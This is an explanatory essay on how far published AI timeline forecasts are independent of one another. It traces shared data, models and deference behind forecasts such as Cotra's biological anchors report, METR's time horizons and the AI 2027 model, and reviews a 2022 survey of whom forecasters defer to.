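# How independent are expert forecasts of AI timelines?

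## What it means for a timeline forecast to be one's own

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. A full forecast is a probability distribution over possible dates. The single year that people quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Governments, companies and funders consult such forecasts when they decide how soon to prepare for more capable AI. Working out a forecast from the evidence takes a lot of effort, and many people take their date, in whole or in part, from someone else. A hundred similar forecasts may therefore contain only as much evidence as a few independent ones, and a reader who treats them as a hundred separate opinions will be far too sure of the answer.

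### What people forecast, and how

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters set different thresholds for both, so a forecast date means little without the definition used.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and other forecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening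 before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People who quote "2050" tend to omit that assumption. Once the 80% is factored in, the answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a median in the later 2050s. The panellists were also forecasting one another's opinions, since the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

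The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the December 2024 round, the researchers gave this a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. They gave the automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2098. So we can't tell from two forecasters' dates whether they agree unless they answered the same question.

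Surveys of this kind are one of the three main ways people produce a date. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's points and then merges the curves into one. Both steps require judgement, and the resulting median need not match any respondent's forecast.

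Another way is to build a quantitative model. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, models the arrival of an "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's simplest model, published in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses three numbers and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI already makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast (an "uplift" of 2), that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. On these estimates, it would climb from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

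The remaining way to arrive at a forecast is personal judgement. At Davos in early 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the industry was six to twelve months from AI that handles most software engineering from end to end, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Surveys and models also rely on judgement. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which is hardly enough time to build a model. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had several authors, but its overall timeline was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, as his colleague Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

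### Deference and the independent impression

Kokotajlo, who builds timeline models for a living, assumes that uplift doubles every five months. His own reading of staff surveys at Anthropic pointed to about three and a half months. He chose a longer figure because, according to the mid-2026 update, he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, two researchers whose subjective sense was that uplift doubles more slowly. At three and a half months per doubling, the simple model gives an arrival in about 15 months instead of 21, so deferring to these two colleagues added about six months to his forecast.

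Deference means adopting another person's or group's judgement in place of, or in addition to, one's own assessment of the evidence. It can be total, as when someone repeats an expert's median, or partial, as in Kokotajlo's case. Being convinced by an argument is not deference. Michael Aird made this distinction in *Independent impressions* (2021), a short post on an effective altruism forum. An independent impression is what a person would believe before giving any weight to what others believe. It can reflect other people's reasons, "but not the mere fact that they believe what they believe". An all-things-considered forecast also gives weight to that fact.

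Suppose Maria has studied the trends and, from them alone, would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%. She then learns that an expert she trusts puts it at 60%, and she gives the expert's judgement the same weight as her own. Her independent impression is still 20%, but her all-things-considered forecast is now 40%, and she would do well to use that forecast to plan her career, as Aird recommends. Suppose four of her friends, who also have independent impressions of 20%, hear the same expert and update in the same way. All five now report 40%. A listener who averages their reports with the expert's gets 43%, while the average of the six underlying impressions is 27%. The expert's opinion has a weight of 58% in the first average and 17% in the second. The expert may deserve the larger weight, but nobody chose it, and the listener doesn't know about it. Aird advises people to keep the two numbers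 separate and say which one they are reporting, partly to prevent information cascades, in which people copy one another until their own evidence stops reaching anyone else.

Impressions and beliefs are harder to separate in practice than in the example. EA Forum's *Independent impression* records that when the idea was new, the economist Robin Hanson objected that there is "a whole range of indirection" between the two. Someone who looked up a fact in an encyclopedia has relied on testimony, whether they did so last week or dimly remember doing so years ago. Likewise, almost nobody who forecasts AI has personally checked the figures on computing power.

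An argument can also persuade people because of who makes it. If a respected researcher gives technical reasons for thinking that AGI is ten years off, a listener may feel persuaded by the reasons when the researcher's reputation mattered more. A reader of a later forum post on timelines raised this possibility, and added that the speaker chooses which reasons to give and might not have mentioned the counterarguments. People can therefore defer without knowing it, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking them whether they did.

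### Three meanings of "independent"

A forecast is independent in origin if the forecaster would have reached it without a given source. It is independent in error if its being wrong would give no reason to expect other forecasts to be wrong in the same direction. It is independent in understanding if the forecaster can defend it, and revise it when the evidence changes, without help. These three senses are easy to confuse, but each can hold when the other two don't.

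An engineer who has never read an AI timeline forecast might say "about twenty years" when asked for one, as she would for any distant technology. Nobody gave her the date, so she came up with it herself. But many other people have the same habit and will miss in the same direction, and she could not say what would change her mind.

A student who repeats an obscure economist's predicted date without following the reasoning would have no forecast without the economist, and cannot defend the one he has. But if nobody else in the group has read the economist, and the economist relied on nothing that the others use, the student's error is unrelated to theirs. His forecast then adds a separate opinion to the group's, but that opinion is the economist's.

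Another case is a junior researcher who took over her supervisor's model three years ago. She has since learned what every parameter does, answers objections to the model, and changed her forecast date on her own when new data came in. Her understanding is her own, but she would never have arrived at this model without her supervisor, and if it leaves out something important, both their forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

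Different groups of forecasters have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), AI experts and the general public had all expected AI to advance too slowly. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% success; AI did so in April. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who expected slightly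 faster progress than occurred.

These groups differ in training and in what they read, so they are unlikely to have all copied one source, although Todd did not look into where their forecasts came from. Todd's account of his own misses suggests a simpler cause. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Others may well have hedged in the same way. Some shared error is unavoidable anyway, because a real surprise affects everyone's forecasts at once. So even if people did not copy each other, their forecasts may not count as separate pieces of evidence.

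Which meaning matters depends on the purpose. When counting the separate opinions behind a set of forecasts, what matters is whether the forecasters' errors are independent. Whether one person's forecast is their own depends on where it came from and how well they understand it, and many forecasts will be only partly the person's own by that standard.

### The worry about borrowed timelines

In October 2022, Sam Clarke raised this problem with the effective altruism community in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state timelines had formed independent impressions of them. People might be treating each other's views as independent even though the community's knowledge of timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Ten was only an illustrative number, and Clarke presented the whole idea as a suspicion,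 along with a survey to find out whom people defer to.

The harm that Clarke put first was overconfidence. People's timelines would be too hard to shift because they think they have more evidence than they do. A community that keeps hearing the same views could come to believe that it has the question "pretty worked out". Small groups whose members mostly talk to each other might converge on a date for no good reason. Clarke allowed that this is not always bad, since it is useful to have different groups working on different assumptions. Lastly, people who never discuss how they defer to others are never forced to check whether their approach makes sense. As a modest remedy, Clarke suggested that people who lack the time to form a view say whose view they are using. The suggested wordings included an admission of not knowing whom to defer to.

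One reader replied with a story from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and when pressed they said only that smart people they trusted thought so. Some of those trusted people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI passed the threshold about a year later. This is only an anecdote, and the reader no longer remembered which threshold it was, but it illustrates Clarke's complaint. Although the forecast was correct, the people repeating it were passing on one opinion, not a dozen independent ones.

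In November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote in *The problem of graceful deference* that most of the resources devoted to reducing the risk of human extinction were being allocated on the presumption that AGI would come in less than a decade. He called this consensus "somewhat overconfident, and also somewhat unreal", meaning that fewer people hold the view on their own account than seem to. He wished people would say that they expect AGI soon mainly because two particular thinkers do, so that critics could examine those two thinkers' arguments instead of aiming at an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

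Benson-Tilsen's worked example is about research strategy, not timelines. Around 2016 he was working on decision theory, and when people asked why, he would give a long technical justification. He now thinks the truer answer was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, was working on it. Many others followed Yudkowsky too. Benson-Tilsen thinks this deference caused a "correlated failure" in which the group put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Wei Dai, who says he argued against several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, objected that people planning to spend their careers on AI risk had no need to defer, because they could have become experts in these questions themselves. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take a whole career. He maintains that some deference is unavoidable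 and that the achievable aim is to make it visible.

Neither Clarke nor Benson-Tilsen measured anything in these posts. The consensus that Benson-Tilsen describes is also local. Half a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for their demanding version of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, their median is later. Benson-Tilsen's two charges also need separate evidence. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which counts against the charge that people with short timelines were overconfident, but doesn't show how many of them had worked those timelines out for themselves.

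### Why agreement alone proves little

People who look at the same good evidence should agree, as astronomers do about the date of the next solar eclipse. Similar timelines therefore do not prove that one forecaster copied another. They also do not prove that the forecasts are right, because copying produces similar timelines too.

Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that such consistency across independent methods "strengthens the signal". That is fair if the methods are independent, but people who answer surveys and bet in markets can read what the modellers publish. The study also notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data,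 often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Astronomers in that position do not disagree so widely. If the evidence on AI leaves so much room for disagreement, a group whose members all give nearly the same date probably has something besides the evidence in common. Its members may be deferring to others, or they may have joined because they already shared the group's outlook.

When one forecaster reaches similar dates by different methods, it can be hard to tell how much the agreement means. The AI Futures Project's full model can estimate the difficulty of reaching an Automated Coder from programmers' uplift, from AI companies' revenue, or from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the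 dates, which is a real safeguard. Still, the forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple model before he set his own uplift figures. The agreement does show that Kokotajlo's date does not depend on any one of the three measures. But he chose the inputs for all three, and they share the rest of the model, so a mistake about how fast AI companies' effective computing power will grow would shift all three dates together.

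## Tracing published forecasts to their sources

Most published timelines come with some account of how the forecaster reached the date, so a reader can often use these accounts to find out what a set of forecasts has in common. For each forecast, the reader can record the exact milestone, the data, the model that turns the data into a date, the assumptions that move the date most, the authors, the reviewers and the earlier forecasts it cites. Any dataset, formula or name that appears in more than one record is a possible shared source.

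A citation does not prove that one forecast depends on another. More than a hundred later posts link to Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which presented the best-known timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but some criticise the forecast and others are newsletters that mention it in passing. Dependence is clear only when the later forecaster acknowledges it or when the same formula or number appears in both works.

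A long list of reviewers can mislead too. The AI 2027 team said that hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario's text. One of the forecasters later said that probably almost none of them had looked at the write-up of the timelines model, which took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. A few forecasters from the company FutureSearch did review the timelines, mainly to estimate values for the model, and the team then added them collectively as a final author. Their estimates were new opinions, but they made them for a model that somebody else had designed.

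Once the records are complete, the overlaps fall into three kinds. One is shared data, which will make all the forecasts that use it go wrong if the measurements are wrong. Sharing sound data does no harm, since everyone should use good data and forecasters can still interpret it differently. A better measurement will also correct all the forecasts at once.

A shared model or assumption is harder to notice than shared data, and it can mislead forecasters even when their data are perfect. Two forecasters who put different numbers into the same formula will get different dates and look independent, but both dates depend on the formula being right.

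Several forecasts share personal judgement when they rely on what the same person believes. If that person's intuition is wrong, nobody can find the mistake by checking data or code, and each forecast that repeats the opinion gives it more weight without adding evidence.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra wrote her report as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors*, a review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the foundation had asked her for the report and probably held most of the money in the field. Cotra warned that the conclusions were not yet the foundation's official view, and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media without context.

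The report estimates when a project could first afford the computation needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra separately estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it.

To estimate the amount, she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has no single answer, so she used six answers, which she called anchors, and weighted each one.

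| Anchor | Central estimate (arithmetic operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

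The neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing as the brain to process the same amount of data. They differ in the "horizon", which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The horizon could be anywhere from one second's worth of data to about 30 years' worth, and Cotra considered it the largest uncertainty in the report. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

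To estimate when a project could afford the required computation, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen roughly a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that a project could afford the required computation by then. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, but she gave it as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

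Several later forecasters adopted the method. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI "takeoff" that kept the brain-based estimate of the computation required and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Epoch AI later estimated the requirement the same way in its model, GATE. A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* wrote that people were wrong to average Cotra's result with results from other methods, because "everyone's timelines should be derived from variations on Ajeya's model". The reviewer argued that the model assumes very little, since users can enter their own estimate of the computation required and their own trends.

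It is much less clear how many people simply adopted the date. Epoch AI thought it likely that Cotra's report had greatly influenced many AI safety researchers and that few people had read all of its 200-odd pages. If both are true, many researchers were using its conclusion without knowing the assumptions behind it. But these were only impressions, and they don't let us trace any particular person's timeline to the report.

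People cited the report as an authority. In one forum exchange, a critic of short timelines worried that they were spreading through information cascades, in which people copy one another's views, and pointed out that the most comprehensive investigation, Cotra's, put the median 35 years away. Kokotajlo replied that information cascades were a big problem but made people's timelines too long, partly because those who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet about it.

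Yudkowsky attacked the method itself in 2021. He did not believe that the brain's computation was much use for estimating how much AI would need, and he expected researchers to find new approaches that would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that a huge, careful document with many alternative calculations would lead readers to "give more authority to the whole thing", however many caveats it contained. He thought uncertainty this large was a reason to discard the calculation.

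Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that Cotra's report was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete, and that it gave people who expected AGI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain no reason to change their minds. He also said the report had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some brain-based arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. He was persuaded by the report rather than deferring to it, but his forecast and Cotra's were still no longer independent in origin.

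The two men disagreed about what readers would do with the report, and neither offered evidence on that. There is now some evidence about the forecast itself. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, finds that no new approach has replaced the one Cotra assumed, and that progress has come largely from more computation, as she expected. Even so, her date was much too late, as Yudkowsky had argued. Alexander is not a detached judge, since he wrote the story in AI 2027, but he uses figures that others compiled.

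Those figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared the models of Cotra and Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in the algorithms, which they had expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200%. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, that compared six image-recognition models on one fairly easy task. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed had halved every 16 months, and Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

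With the original inputs, Cotra's model had a median of 2053 by Alexander's account, and Davidson's had 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's gives 2030. Both of the original dates depended on the same mistaken growth rate, though a reader in 2023 could easily have taken them for two separate forecasts that AGI was unlikely in the near future. The reviewer's claim that the model assumed very little was true of its structure, but most people who use a model keep its default inputs.

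Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, so anyone who kept quoting 2050 after that was deferring to a forecast she had given up.

### How a task length becomes a date

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave forecasters a more direct measure to extrapolate than the brain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon" of an AI model. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR timed people on 170 software and research tasks. For each AI model, it then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and read off the length at which the chance was 50%. The best models at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

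Turning this into a date takes three numbers: the horizon today, the time it takes to double, and the horizon that would count as reaching the milestone. If the doubling time stays constant, then

time to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon).

The AI 2027 forecast of April 2025 used this method to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at the leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, which is shorter than METR's headline figure because they required 80% success, and they assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed sharply about the horizon required. Nikola Jurkovic thought tasks of a month and a half would be enough, while Lifland thought the horizon had to reach ten years.

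In a working year of 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings away and Lifland's just over 16. That makes 45 months for Jurkovic and 73 for Lifland, so the disagreement is worth more than two years. But both forecasters also gave a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that assumption the same thresholds are 29 and 37 months away. The required horizons still differ by a factor of 80, but the dates are now only eight months apart. Someone who saw only those dates might think that two people had independently reached similar answers, when in fact most of the agreement comes from the curve they both used. (All these figures leave out the model's further adjustments, including one for AI speeding up its own development.)

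In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) explained in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* why this curve has such an effect. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point whatever its starting length. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the superexponential curve would produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters had nevertheless entered the 10% as a fixed number, with no uncertainty. When another reader cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also gave weight to curves that don't reach an infinite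 horizon in finite time.

The forecasters preferred a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". According to the write-up, it began by fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. But titotal read the code and found, instead of a curve, the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach the required score. Lifland said that the curve had "informed" these estimates, though they differed a good deal from its result. A reader who relied on the write-up would have wrongly recorded RE-Bench data, rather than personal judgement, as the source of the estimates.

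METR's data alone does little to narrow down when a superhuman coder will arrive. To show this, titotal drew six curves that each fit the data if one accepts some plausible reason for ignoring certain points. The curves put its arrival anywhere from less than a year away to never. So when several people extrapolate the data to the same year, they must have made similar choices about the curve and the threshold. The next step is to find out whether they made those choices separately.

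The forecasters accepted some of this criticism and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing the problems the two critics found moved the median of the horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine months of the shift in the median came from fixing the main problem titotal found, a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI.

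They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. titotal finds the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable. Even if one accepts it, the argument doesn't show when the bend begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time, and those details determine the forecast date.

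It is also unclear how much the scenario's date came from the published model. Kokotajlo recalls that the team first set AGI in 2027 because that was his median, which he based on arguments about training AI to act as an agent and on a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. The later modelling, with some new evidence, moved his median to 2028. He says the team left the scenario as it was, but would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. On this account, the model served partly as a check on an existing date, and Kokotajlo's judgement and the model are not two separate sources for 2027.

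The reconstruction also shows a link between AI 2027 and Cotra. The team's practice scenario used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model, and *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* confirms that this model "inspired many of our modeling choices". Through Davidson, AI 2027 inherited Cotra's way of thinking about progress in terms of computation and automated research. The AI 2027 team used METR's horizons instead of Cotra's brain-based estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

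### What the 2026 versions added

The AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model still started from METR's trend, but related it to effective compute instead of calendar time. Progress could therefore slow if chips or investment ran short, and speed up as AI automated more research. Kokotajlo called METR's trend the best single source of evidence and said he was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much. When he switched from a superexponential to an exponential trend and kept his other inputs fixed, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

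There were good reasons to be nervous about METR's measurements. The larger test suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and the best models can now do many of those. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little to mark an upper limit. METR also doesn't measure every model, and says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some releases for lack of capacity.

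Forecasters must also decide which part of the trend to extend. METR still finds a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Recent models have improved faster, and in early 2026 Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months and Lifland four and a half. Ten more doublings would take more than five years at the long-run rate and a little over three at Kokotajlo's. According to the AI Futures Project, the new measurements were among the main reasons both men brought their medians forward by more than a year in the first quarter. *METR Time Horizons*, by a different writer, uses the same release and suggests a median of about three years to AGI at the current pace, though it adds that the pace will probably slow. If the recent acceleration is partly due to which tasks happen to be in the suite, all three forecasts are too early for the same reason.

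The first-quarter update also gave a little weight to the views of some researchers at AI companies whom the AI Futures Project respects. These researchers were predicting automated AI research even sooner than the project was. The forecasters reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then. This reasoning is fair, but a reader who takes the companies' own predictions as independent support for the project's forecast will count those researchers' views twice.

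By the middle of 2026 the project had added the other two measures, programmers' uplift and AI companies' revenue, and it now gives uplift the most weight. Neither measure depends on how METR chose its tasks, so a flaw in the task suite would affect the forecast less than before. However, both rely on data about Anthropic. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift is growing relies mainly on surveys of the company's staff, and the growth rate assumed for revenue is a discounted version of Anthropic's. For the present level of uplift, he also considered a METR study of programmers and a private estimate by Greenblatt, so the uplift measure still depends partly on METR's work and a colleague's judgement.

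The new measures still have some value. Staff at an AI company probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the forecasters acknowledge, but if that exaggeration stayed constant, the growth rate would be roughly right. The doubling time would look too short only if the bias had grown. Sales and surveys are also prone to different errors. Still, one unusually fast-growing company may not be typical of the industry, and a forecast for "the leading AI company" that relies on it twice has less support than three separate measures would provide.

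### Who gets into a summary

Many people see only a list or an average of forecasts, which depends on whom the compiler thought to include. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who gathered predictions for the research group Convergence, has described starting with a list of well-known people in the field, searching for any date they had given in the past few years, then looking for gaps and repeating the process. Many people on the list had never published a date.

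The resulting sample leaned heavily in one direction. Qureshi was new to AI safety and suspected that newcomers first hear of people who are especially worried about AI in the near future. To compensate, Qureshi looked for known sceptics and chose Robin Hanson, partly because Hanson had put rough numbers to his view, which many sceptics don't. This was sensible, but it left one economist to represent everyone who doubts short timelines and doesn't publish a date. Qureshi also missed a forecast by the group Samotsvety, and learned of it only afterwards from a reader's comment. A finished table of predictions would show none of this, and few compilers describe their choices so frankly.

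For its 2023 literature review of timelines, Epoch AI had its staff rate how much they trusted each forecast, and used the ratings as weights in an average. The staff rated Cotra's report highest among the models that forecast AI from the mechanics of its development, and Samotsvety's forecast highest among those that relied on judgement. Epoch published the weights, so readers can see how the staff's views shaped the average and substitute their own weights. But each rating measures trust in one forecast alone, so if two highly rated forecasts had the same source, the average would give that source the weight of both.

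Epoch AI is a fairly important shared source. It has summarised Cotra's report, rated it, built a model on the same foundations, and supplied the data that others used to correct Davidson's report. Even if Epoch does all of this well, it can pass on its own blind spots in each role.

The table below traces eight forecasts in use in 2026. Five come from two families of models, the AI Futures Model and the descendants of Cotra's report, both of which measure progress in effective compute. "Not established" means that the published accounts don't give enough information to tell. It isn't evidence of independence, least of all for the surveys, whose respondents may have read any of the other forecasts.

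| Forecast | Data | Model or main assumption | Other people's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder by mid-2028 (early 2026; slightly earlier since) | METR's horizons; since mid-2026 also Anthropic's surveys and revenue | AI Futures Model | Lifland and Greenblatt on the growth of uplift; some AI company researchers |
| Lifland: Automated Coder by mid-2030 (early 2026) | As for Kokotajlo | AI Futures Model | Some AI company researchers |
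| A third AI Futures forecaster: 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 | As for Kokotajlo, plus early tests of AI's research judgement | AI Futures Model | Not established |
| *METR Time Horizons*: AGI in about three years (early 2026) | METR's horizons | Recent trend continues | Not established |
| Davidson's model, rerun by Crox: AGI in 2030 | Epoch AI's figures on computation and algorithms | Brain-based requirement, from Cotra | Davidson's remaining inputs |
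| Epoch AI's GATE model: AGI in 2034 | Not established | Brain-based requirement, as in Cotra's report | Not established |
| AI Impacts survey: high-level machine intelligence by 2042 | Not established | None common to all respondents | Not established |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Not established | None common to all respondents | Panellists predict the panel's own future verdict |

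## Asking forecasters whom they defer to

Most people with a view on AI timelines have never published how they arrived at it, so the simplest way to find out is to ask them. Sam Clarke, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this in October 2022 with a short questionnaire that Kokotajlo had suggested. It was linked from the post that raised the worry about people borrowing their timelines from others.

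### Clarke's survey

The questionnaire asked people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could also answer with their own "inside view", which here means an independent impression. Anyone could respond, and 91 users of two closely linked discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, did so.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) gives the results as charts and rough ratios. The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came next. Each of these four was named at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list, which ended with names that only one respondent gave.

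A plain tally counts a third choice as much as a first, so Clarke also tried a weighted score, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall picture, so Cotra's lead did not depend on giving lower choices equal weight.

Counting people separately can hide how concentrated the answers are. If a respondent names Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, for example, all three may be relying on much the same analysis. McCaffary explains in *AI timelines deference* that the survey's analysts grouped people who had written a report together or had often expressed similar views in public. One cluster, which they named after Open Philanthropy, contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. Another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. A third contained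 only Kokotajlo.

Cotra alone had at least twice as many mentions as Kokotajlo. If the four people in the middle group were mentioned about equally often, the Open Philanthropy cluster of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had at least four times as many mentions as Kokotajlo. Clarke acknowledged that other groupings were possible.

The names varied more than Clarke had expected, which counts against the strongest form of the worry, that nearly everyone's timeline comes from the same ten or so people. More respondents named themselves than Clarke had expected. Fewer relied on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, or on the AI Impacts surveys. Clarke was glad of that, since many of the researchers in those surveys seem to hold inconsistent views and forecasting AGI isn't their job.

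Other groups may rely on different sources. A forum user, Vasco Grilo, compared the survey's answers with Epoch AI staff's ratings of published forecasts. The staff gave more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety than the respondents did, and less to Cotra.

### How far to believe the answers

The 91 respondents were self-selected, and Clarke warned that they probably don't represent the forums' users, let alone everyone who discusses AI timelines or makes decisions that depend on them. They also found the questionnaire through a post which argued that few people have independent impressions. The post may have made some readers more honest about deferring and others keener to report a view of their own.

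A ranking doesn't show how much a respondent relies on each source. Someone who relies 90% on Cotra and 5% on each of two other people can give the same ranking as someone who splits their trust 40, 35 and 25, and the weighted score treats them alike. Respondents who name the same person may also have different forecasts in mind. Cotra had revised her median two months before the survey, so two respondents who deferred to her completely could have held dates ten years apart.

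It is also unclear what counts as one's own view. Clarke asked how much effort a person has to spend on an argument before they can accept it without deferring, and respondents may have drawn the line in different places. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* includes a sample statement from an imaginary person who spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's biological anchors model. That person could reasonably answer "my own view" or "Cotra".

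People on these forums admire those who have worked out a view for themselves, which gives respondents a reason to claim they have done so. Anonymity may not help much, because people may also dislike admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. One reader suggested that the results really answered the question "Who do people claim to defer to?"

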